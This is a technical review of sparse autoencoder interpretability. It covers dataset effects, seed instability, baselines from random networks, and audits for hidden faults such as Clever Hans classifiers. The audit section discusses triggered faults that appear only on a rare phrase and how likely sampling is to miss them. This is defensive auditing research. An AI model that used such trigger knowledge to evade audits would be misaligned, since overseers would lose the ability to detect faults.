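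Adding text on the topic of interest takes far fewer resources. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that a search of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE found few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant latents concerned materials for dangerous or illegal products in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts was specifically about modifying pathogens.

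The frequency argument predicts this result, but the result is preliminary. Anthropic gives no figures for the amount of text the researchers added, the number of new latents or any loss of latents for other topics. Synthetic text also has a distinctive style, so some new latents could represent that style instead of the topic.

### SAEs for a single subject

A researcher who cares about only one subject can train or adapt an SAE for it. Jacob Drori compared three ways to do this for Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, using collections of textbooks with 1 to 10 million tokens each:

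- fine-tune a general SAE on the textbooks
- train a small new SAE on the textbooks alone
- train a small SAE to reproduce the errors that the general SAE makes on the textbooks, and add its output to the general SAE's.

The first two methods were slightly better at preserving the model's predictions on the textbooks, but fine-tuning hardly changed the latents. Their top-activating examples stayed the same, so a reader would have given them the same names. The SAE trained on errors found latents that were much rarer in web text and less similar to the existing ones. In a blind comparison of 100 of its latents with 100 from the small SAE trained directly on the textbooks, Drori and a second rater judged the error-trained SAE's latents to be more specific to the subject, for both mathematics and biology. Although this was a small study of one model, it clearly shows that fine-tuning can improve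 reconstruction without finding new concepts.

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested the third method with far more data, a billion tokens for each of three subjects. The table shows the share of variance explained for one of these subjects, United Nations debates, in the language model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | General web text | UN debates |
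|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.719 | 0.693 |
| 1,024 extra latents, trained on the original SAE's errors | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| 1,024 extra latents, added to the original dictionary | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 0.515 | 0.850 |

Here fine-tuning changed the SAE a great deal, giving the best reconstruction of the debates but badly damaging the reconstruction of other text. This result may differ from Drori's because there was at least 100 times as much data. The two ways of adding latents performed almost equally well on the debates, so most of that gain seems to come from the extra latents and relevant text, regardless of the training target.

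The benefit also depends on what the original SAE had already learned. On Russian text, the extra latents raised the variance explained from 0.455 to 0.725 for the Qwen model's SAE, but only from 0.657 to 0.713 for a public Llama 3.1 SAE.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models only on medical text, about 50 million tokens of exam and research questions. With the same number of active latents, these SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Google DeepMind's general SAEs. Their latents included "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", whereas the examples listed for a general SAE included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Some of this advantage was expected, because the SAEs trained on web text and chat also did best on their own kind of text.

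### Finding more data, or changing the loss

There often isn't enough text about a rare subject to train on. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) took a few examples and searched a large general collection for similar passages. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens from research papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text, then fine-tuned a general SAE on that text. Its latents covered more of the rare words in physics papers than the latents of an SAE fine-tuned on the whole collection. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when they tested the SAEs on physics text in a different format.

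They also tried the method on a classifier that sorts biographies into professors and nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers used labelled biographies of men and women in both professions to find the latents most responsible for this, then removed them. The lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession was then 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. When they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so the specialised SAEs had almost no advantage.

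Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the loss combines different inputs. Instead of the average, they minimise

tilted loss = (1/t) · ln(average of e^(t × loss))

For t close to 0, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, the inputs with the largest losses dominate. With t = 2, for example, an input with a loss of 5 has e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much weight as an input with a loss of 1. In a small test model, the tilted loss reduced the errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, it also made the latents easier to describe, which fine-tuning with the ordinary loss did not. But a large loss doesn't always indicate a rare concept, because garbled text can also be hard to reconstruct and would get the same extra weight.

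*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead changes the sparsity term, penalizing frequently active latents more so that underused ones can become active more easily. Neither change to the loss requires choosing a topic, but adding text does. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE can miss relevant concepts if the starting examples are unrepresentative. These data-based methods are therefore better suited to studying a known concern than to discovering one that nobody suspected.

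### Concepts that always occur together

More text doesn't help separate two concepts that always occur together. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1, and every input that contains one also contains the other. The activations then contain only the sum of the two directions. Infinitely many pairs of vectors have that sum and reconstruct the activations equally well, so reconstruction error can't distinguish the true pair from the others.

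The sparsity term favours merging the concepts. If A and B have separate latents, their activations sum to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent along the combined direction needs an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.41, and the other latent can then represent something else.

To separate the concepts, the dataset needs inputs that contain A without B and B without A. The merged latent reconstructs these badly, leaving half of the squared length unexplained. For example, if a model refuses every harmful request in the data and nothing else, an SAE can't distinguish "harmful request" from "request about to be refused". The researcher would have to add harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. (If the strengths of A and B vary independently, the activations spread out over a plane, which gives an SAE some information even without such inputs.)

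Even a large dictionary may contain a latent for a combination of concepts as well as one for each concept, because the combined latent lowers the sparsity term whenever the concepts occur together. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that SAEs learn common combinations for this reason, although newer types of SAE have reduced the problem.

A very narrow dataset can instead split one concept into many. Suppose every text is about harm, and half concern poison, again with a strength of 0.5. Harm now has a base rate of 1, so the SAE's constant term can represent it and a latent for it adds nothing. The value of a latent for poison is p(1 − p)a² = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625, 500 times its value in web text. The SAE is likely to learn latents for poison and other kinds of harm, but none for harm in general.

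O'Neill and colleagues argue that narrow data reduce this kind of fragmentation. But their main evidence is better reconstruction and more accurate descriptions, neither of which measures how many latents share a concept. Mixing the specialised text with ordinary text is probably safer, because the general concept still varies between inputs.

### How much data an SAE needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, directly tested the effect of dataset size. They trained four types of SAE on web text for three language models: Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. The SAEs trained on the full dataset used 500 million activation vectors, one per token, and the others used random samples of 5, 25 or 50 million.

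Small samples were enough for good reconstruction. One score measures how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, from 0 (no better than setting the activations to zero) to 1 (no loss). On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs, a common recent type, scored only 0.007 higher with the full dataset than with 5 million vectors, and 0.002 higher than with 50 million. Most other scores did not improve steadily with more data, and one got worse for ReLU SAEs, which use the original sparsity term. That score measures how reliably a latent responds to its whole concept, without more specific latents responding in its place to some of the cases.

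The individual latents depended much more on the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in an SAE trained on less data with one in the full-data SAE, choosing the pairs to maximise total cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosines were above 0.7.

| Model | Type of SAE | Shared latents, 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
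|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The figures are much higher without the requirement on the cosines, for example 66.6% for the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 5 million vectors. But agreement between the two pairings is weak evidence that the matched latents have the same meaning. One pair on which they agreed consisted of a latent for medical topics and a latent for mathematical expressions and code. In another, with cosines averaging above 0.8, both latents responded to comparatives such as "more than".

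The maximum possible share is unclear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights shared only 30% of their latents, so 28.9% may be close to the maximum for some SAEs. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the data. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected vector only once, but with their batches of 2,048, 5 million vectors are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the SAEs trained on less data also had fewer steps, some of the difference may come from less training.

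The paper also proves that SAEs trained on a random sample and on the full dataset converge to the same latents as the sample and the dataset grow, provided that training succeeds and the loss has a single best set of latents. The shared latents can still be wrong. For example, if two concepts always occur together, every SAE might learn a single latent that merges them.

The small samples are less adequate for rare concepts than the reconstruction scores suggest. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about five times in 5 million tokens and 500 times in 500 million. If a method missed that concept, its average reconstruction error would barely change.

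Ghosh and colleagues also compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the vector farthest from those already chosen. This gives unusual activations a larger share of the data without anyone having to choose a topic. In Gemma 2 2B, vectors in the 5-million farthest-point sample averaged 29% longer than those in the full dataset, while random samples closely matched the full dataset. The table shows the average effect on three scores for BatchTopK SAEs on that model. Positive numbers favour farthest-point sampling.

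| Score | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | −0.023 | −0.009 | −0.005 |
| Accuracy of the latents' descriptions | +0.026 | +0.027 | +0.025 |
| Removing a spurious correlation from a classifier | −0.090 | −0.067 | −0.084 |

The description result for 5 million and the classifier result for 50 million are not statistically significant. Across all models and SAE types, farthest-point sampling gave more accurate descriptions in 79% of comparisons.

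Sparsity may explain part of the difference between farthest-point and random sampling. On Qwen3-8B, one BatchTopK SAE had 63 active latents per token with farthest-point sampling and 86 with random sampling. Having fewer active latents usually worsens reconstruction and may also make latents easier to describe. In one set of ReLU SAEs trained on all 500 million vectors, the description score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 as the number of active latents fell from 788 to 112. Comparing the two sampling methods at equal sparsity would separate the effect of sampling from that of sparsity. Counting the rare concepts each method finds would also help, since a more accurate description may be of a concept that both methods would have found.

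## Features found in untrained networks and across random seeds

Changing the amount of training data can change most of an SAE's latents while barely affecting its scores. Some latents may reflect what the network learned, but others could reflect the text or the SAE's random initial weights. To separate these influences, researchers have trained SAEs on untrained networks and trained several SAEs that differ only in their initial weights.

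### Scores for networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their internal weights and token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens).

| Version | Internal weights | Token embeddings |
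|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Learned |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

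The re-randomised versions keep the scale of the trained weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. In the control, a word such as "dog" gets a different vector every time it occurs, so the activations contain no information about the text.

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active per token. The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, and the language model Llama 3.1 70B described each one from its top examples. In the main test, the model used the description to predict whether the latent was active on highlighted tokens in a text. The score is an AUC, so guessing gives 0.5.

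The random versions scored relatively badly in the 70-million-parameter model, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores of the two versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. This trend fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Scores tended to fall towards the later layers in the models with up to 410 million parameters, but the one-billion-parameter model showed no overall decline.

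The SAEs also reconstructed the random versions roughly as well as they did the trained model, and much better than the control. The re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, probably because they preserve the scale of its weights. Training SAEs for two of the models on a billion tokens instead of 100 million did not change the overall pattern of results.

Description scores were a poor indicator of SAE quality too. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also trained much smaller SAEs with only four active latents per token. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their latents got similar description scores.

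### How a random network passes on the structure of text

Text has a sparse structure of its own, since any passage contains only a few of the words and topics that could occur. Suppose that the vector x entering a layer is a sum of a few directions:

x = Dz

The columns of D are the directions, and z lists the amount of each, with zeros for most of them. If the layer simply multiplies x by a random matrix W, its output is

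Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same. An SAE trained on the output can therefore find the same sparse pattern as one trained on the input, as long as W doesn't make the directions too similar to tell apart. The pattern comes from the data, and the network can preserve it without training.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues tested the effect of these steps by passing artificial sparse data through a small random network, and found that an SAE could still represent the output sparsely. The same network also made data without built-in sparse structure easier to represent sparsely. Some of the structure could therefore come from the network's architecture, and the researchers leave open how much the data and the architecture each contribute in language models.

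The simplest structure for a language model to preserve is the identity of each token. The largest Pythia model has 4,096 dimensions per layer, so its SAEs had 262,144 latents for a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Each SAE could give every token its own latent and have most left over. The smallest model has 512 dimensions, so its SAEs had only 32,768 latents, and some might have had to cover several unrelated tokens. This could help explain why the random versions of the small model scored worse.

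### Where trained and random networks differ

The latents themselves suggest that random networks mostly preserve words. In the largest model with all weights re-randomised, one latent in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Before training, a latent in layer 12 responded to "trainers" for both sports shoes and medical simulators. In the trained model, by contrast, a latent in layer 8 responded to "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies, and its description mentioned growth and business. (Three examples can't show whether it also responds to those words in other contexts.)

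Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Here pᵢ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token i in its top examples. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to ten tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. In trained models, the average entropy rose towards the later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

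Entropy has to be combined with the description score to identify abstract concepts, since the control, whose activations were unrelated to the text, had high entropy throughout. In the random versions, latents that responded to many different tokens tended to get poor descriptions. Some latents in the trained model responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well, and these are the best candidates for concepts that the network learned.

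The similar average scores therefore don't show that the SAEs found the same features. The test measures how well a description predicts a latent's activations, and a description such as "the word Stark" can predict them as well as a description of an abstract concept can. The experiment does show that a high average score doesn't prove that the SAE found learned concepts. Heap and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion.

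The scores also can't show whether the trained network uses its features, because nobody changed a feature and observed the output. One standard measure is how much worse the model's predictions get when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. This measure isn't useful for a random network, because its predictions are very poor either way.

A more direct comparison would be to run the same text through both networks and correlate their latents' activations token by token. Comparing the latents' directions would not work, because the two networks use different coordinates. If a latent from the trained network has a close counterpart in the random one, it probably reflects the words in the text. Such counterparts may be rarer for other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess that found SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models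 than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not appear as sparse patterns in the input.

### SAEs that differ only in their starting weights

An SAE's latents also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed, the number that determines those weights. They matched the latents one to one, using the same strict rule that Ghosh and colleagues later used.

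The 30% overlap in the previous section was between two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B. For SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on the smaller Pythia-160M, it was 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was higher for SAEs with fewer latents, fewer active latents per token or longer training. It was also higher for the original ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

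Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was 86.5% accurate at identifying texts that activated it. Its paired latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. Although both SAEs were trained on the same network and data, a researcher who trained only the second might not have found a latent for the citations.

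In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The average rate was around 75%, far above the 30% for Llama, but the model, SAE size and matching rule all differ, so no single rate of overlap applies to every SAE.

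The stable latents also had a larger effect on the network's predictions. When the researchers removed latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2, removing stable latents damaged its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because these are active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents were more likely to concern fragments of words. "Substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

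An unstable latent can still reflect real structure. If many concepts have directions in the same plane, an SAE can describe the activations there using several different sets of directions, and its starting weights may determine which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

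They found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they covered much the same space in each SAE even though the individual latents differed. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, although this doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises in this way. More training helped, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

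When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, although many still had high description scores. They could therefore tell the trained network from the random one by the stability of the latents but not by the descriptions.

That result is a little surprising, because latents for single words should be easy to find again. The reason may be that each SAE has only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so each might group the words differently. A larger SAE could be more stable on the random network, so a stable latent is not necessarily one that the network learned.

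### Telling a change of data from a change of seed

Suppose two SAEs trained on news with different seeds share only 30% of their latents, as do two trained on chat, while an SAE trained on news and another trained on chat share 25%. The change of dataset accounts for a drop of only 5 percentage points, and most of the 75% mismatch between the news and chat SAEs would have occurred without it.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, an online forum post, reports both kinds of comparison for GPT-2 small. A latent counts as matched if its direction is close enough to a direction in the other SAE. The seed figures in the table are for SAEs with 12,288 latents.

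| What differed between the SAEs | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Seed only, trained on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Seed only, trained on TinyStories | 56% |
| Data: the Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Data: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Data: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Data: TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories, while the others are large general collections. Changing the data reduced the overlap much more than changing the seed did, and latents from the most dissimilar collections overlapped least. This is reasonable evidence that the dataset affects the latents separately from the seed.

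However, each figure seems to come from a single pair of SAEs, so the table doesn't show how much the overlap would vary across repeated runs. The overlap also depends on settings other than the dataset. On TinyStories, increasing the number of active latents from 16 to 64 reduced it to 33%, close to the figure for the Pile and RedPajama, so comparisons between datasets need to keep such settings fixed.

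SAEs trained on two different datasets look more alike if they share a seed, because corresponding latents start from the same direction and may not move far during training. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains why earlier researchers could match so many latents between layers of Gemma 2, where all the SAEs had the same seed.

Initialization may also affect the results on dataset size. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same index in their dictionaries, 1,507 in one pair and 2,782 in the other. Each dictionary has at least 16,384 latents, so these matches would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, SAEs with independent starts would probably have shared even fewer latents than the study found.

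A fair test would be to train several SAEs on each dataset, all with different seeds, and compare the feature overlap between SAEs trained on the same dataset with the overlap between SAEs trained on different datasets. Other measures need the same comparison, such as how well SAEs trained on web text and on chat reconstruct the refusal direction.

### SAEs as tools for describing data

Some researchers use SAEs to learn about a dataset. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially useful for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, such as those that predict which news headlines attract readers. Here the network is a tool for measuring the data, so the results are supposed to change when the data changes.

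*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses an SAE trained on CLIP's activations to find biases in collections of labelled images. For each class, it calculates each latent's average activation. It then measures how much CLIP's confidence in the class falls when the part of the image that activates the latent is hidden, and how much confidence remains when only that part is visible. Parts of a turtle should matter much more in this test than the sand around it. If a latent is unusually active for a class but isn't needed to recognise it, the method marks it as a possible bias. In ImageNet, about 75% of the photographs of leatherback sea turtles show them on beaches and only 15% underwater.

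*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) compares two image collections by running both through the same image encoder and SAE, then measures how much each latent's activation distribution differs between them. In one test, both collections were mostly ordinary pictures of dogs, but about 5% of the pictures in one also showed surfboards and about 5% in the other also showed motorcycles. Across tests of this kind, the method's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.55 to the correct answers, compared with 0.30 for a method based on image captions.

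In both cases the network and the SAE stay fixed, so any difference found between two collections comes from the images. The beach latent shows that ImageNet's turtles are usually on beaches, but finding out whether a classifier trained on ImageNet relies on the beach would require testing that classifier.

The network still matters because CLIP has to distinguish beaches from other backgrounds before an SAE can isolate them, and a random network might not. Flora and colleagues also warn that their method can miss a difference between collections if the SAE has no latent for it, so they add a second method that picks the images most typical of each collection and has a model caption them.

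### Controls for claims about the network

To support a claim that a network learned a concept, researchers should compare the network with a randomised version of it, using the same text and SAE settings. Re-randomising the trained weights probably gives a better baseline than the step-0 checkpoint, because it preserves the weights' scale. The comparison should cover individual latents as well as average scores. If a latent labelled "requests about explosives" has a close counterpart in the randomised network, it may only be detecting the word "bomb".

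Training SAEs with different random seeds shows whether a latent depends on the SAE's starting weights. If a latent does not reappear, the researcher can check whether a combination of latents in the other SAEs covers the same direction before concluding that the concept is absent.

Neither comparison shows that the network uses the concept. To show that, a researcher has to change the latent's activation and check whether the network's output changes as expected. This test also needs a random baseline, as Korznikov and colleagues found when they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and constrained some of the SAEs' weights to stay at or near random values. In one version the latents' directions were fixed, and in another each could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

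The researchers tested whether the latents could be used to edit facts. For example, they copied some latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs with completely fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. SAEs with partly fixed directions did as well as ordinary ones or better, reaching 0.78 in one setting.

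SAEs with partly fixed random directions could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Completely fixed directions can't move toward a concept in this way, and their lower scores suggest that learning the directions helps.

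Even so, 0.57 to 0.62 is a high score for random directions. The editing test learns which latents to copy, and with 73,728 to choose from, it can probably combine directions that are individually meaningless into a useful change. A successful edit that uses many latents is therefore weak evidence about any one of them. A stricter test would change a single latent, chosen in advance from its description, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change along a random direction.

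## Audits whose inputs leave out the fault

An audit here means a search for unwanted concepts or behaviour in a finished model. The controls in the previous section help a researcher check whether the network learned a concept that a method has reported. When an audit finds nothing unwanted, the researcher instead needs to know how likely the method was to find a fault if there was one, which depends heavily on the inputs.

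### What an empty result rules out

Suppose a fault appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and the trigger has a base rate of p. A random sample of n inputs misses every occurrence with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If 1 in 100,000 inputs contains the trigger, a random probe dataset of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no triggers. The audit would probably miss the fault, yet a service that handles ten million requests a day would receive the trigger about 100 times a day.

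The same formula gives the trigger rates that can be ruled out when a sample contains no triggers. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of samples of n inputs would contain no triggers.

| Random inputs | Chance of missing a trigger with a rate of 1 in 100,000 | Rates that zero hits exclude with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | above 0.03% (1 in 3,300) |
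| 100,000 | 37% | above 0.003% (1 in 33,000) |
| 300,000 | 5% | above 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | above 0.0003% (1 in 330,000) |

These figures assume that the researcher notices every occurrence. Label-free methods miss many of them, because a single unusual input has to reach the top of some neuron's list or belong to a concept for which the SAE has a latent. If the researcher notices only one occurrence in ten, the audit needs ten times as many inputs.

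The figures also apply only to the population that the researcher sampled. Finding no hits in 10,000 English conversations provides no evidence about Arabic ones, and if the trigger never occurs in the sampled population, a larger sample won't help. Adding inputs on a particular topic can greatly raise the trigger's base rate, but someone has to suspect that topic first. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 inputs give a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

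When a behaviour is a matter of degree, a small test can show more than whether it occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each query produces a given behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate from a test to much heavier use. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. However, researchers must name the behaviour in advance, and the extrapolation presumably holds only for more queries of the same kind. A model that behaves normally until it receives one particular phrase might show no trend to extrapolate.

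### A source tag on photographs of horses

In the best-known case of a standard test missing a fault, a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) named such faults after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

The classifier was an older type, not a neural network. It summarises the local patterns in eight regions of an image (the whole image, three strips and four quarters) and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. Its training images came from Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from one horse-themed website and had the site's tag near the bottom, often in the left corner. Dividing the image into regions probably made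 it easy for the classifier to use a mark in a fixed place.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared this classifier with a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives both models' average precision on the Pascal test images for all six animals in the collection.

| Class | Older classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Cat | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
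| Cow | 47.6% | 61.1% |
| Bird | 45.9% | 80.8% |
| Dog | 42.3% | 76.2% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The score for horses looks excellent. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, and about a fifth of the test horses had the tag, so relying on it also gave correct answers in the test. In hindsight, one clue is that the older classifier was 13 to 35 points behind the network on every other animal but only one point behind on horses. A researcher looking for faults would probably have started with the dogs and birds, where the classifier did badly, rather than the horses.

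Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out what the classifier relied on. This method passes the score for a class back through the model one layer at a time. If a unit received 30% of its input from one earlier unit, it passes 30% of its share of the score back to that unit. Every pixel ends up with a number. These numbers add up to approximately the class score, and researchers can draw them as a heatmap. For many horse photographs, the heatmap was brightest over the tag.

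Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps carefully, so the researchers grouped them automatically:

1. They made a heatmap for each test photograph of a horse and shrank it to a grid of 20 by 20 numbers.
2. They linked each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is roughly the logarithm of the number of heatmaps.
3. They recorded the links in a matrix W and the number of links of each heatmap in a diagonal matrix D, then calculated the eigenvalues of L = D − W. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. A few values close to zero, followed by a jump, indicate groups with few links between them.
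4. They looked at examples from each group.

The researchers used a normalised version of L, which has the same property. They found four groups. The classifier relied on a horse and rider in one, on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. These separate groups did not appear when the researchers grouped the photographs themselves or the neural network's heatmaps. The pattern therefore came from how the older classifier used the photographs, which is what an audit is meant to find.

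Editing the images confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. It no longer classified a photograph of a horse as a horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a sports car on a meadow as a horse when they added one. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

The grouping needed no labels for tags or hurdles, only the class label that picked out the horses, but it did need photographs with tags. On untagged horses, no heatmap could have lit up over a tag, and the researchers would have seen only the groups for riders and hurdles. An accuracy test would have needed untagged photographs to reveal the fault, because the classifier found considerably more of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. Its score would have dropped on untagged photographs, although the drop alone would not have pointed to the tag. Matching the probe dataset to the training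 data therefore let the grouping reveal the fault but would have hidden it from an accuracy test.

A few tagged photographs might not have been enough to reveal the fault. With 300 heatmaps, k is about six, so each heatmap is linked to six others and a completely separate group must have at least seven members. If only 1% of the 300 horse photographs had a tag, their three heatmaps would have been linked to those of untagged photographs, and a researcher who relied on the eigenvalues would probably have missed them.

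The procedure rediscovered the tag in the horse photographs, which people had already noticed when inspecting individual heatmaps. It also found a fault they had overlooked. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes this usually produced bands of plain blue, and the network had learned to treat plain bands at the top and bottom as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the bands with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other method of making the image square. An audit using only photographs that were already square could not have found this fault, even if it had included every type of aeroplane.

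### Artefacts in models trained without labels

Many current image models learn from images alone or from images with captions, and other people then build classifiers on them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found similar faults in these models, and every classifier built on them may inherit those faults.

Their medical example uses PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a public collection that included cases with and without COVID-19. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's vectors reached 88.6% accuracy, with the two diagnoses weighted equally. It classified every image from the National Institutes of Health correctly, but in the smaller collection it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the X-rays without it. The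 overall score did not show this difference, and someone who didn't know that the images came from two sources could not have calculated the separate scores.

Kauffmann and colleagues then used a method related to the heatmap one, which takes two images and shows which pairs of features make their vectors similar. Pairs of COVID-19 X-rays had similar vectors partly because both images had writing on them. The check could be run without knowing where the images came from, but it could reveal this fault only because the images included writing.

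They also looked for artefacts in general image models, then changed the test images so that the artefact no longer helped:

| Model | Task | Change to the test images | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Types of truck | The same logo on every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | Types of fish | Only images with people, classes balanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Types of fish | Only images with people, classes balanced | 83.1% | 75.6% |
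| D2Neighbors | Factory defects | Smoother method of resizing | 0.92 (F1) | 0.80 (F1) |

The first three drops are modest, and photographs of fish with people in them may be harder to classify for other reasons. But a classifier trained with labels was generally more stable, which suggests that harder images don't fully explain the drops. The last row shows a more serious failure. D2Neighbors scores a product by how far its picture lies from pictures of faultless products. Resizing the pictures with a better method removed fine detail that the scores had partly depended on, and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The products hadn't changed, so an audit that varied only the products and their defects would have missed the problem.

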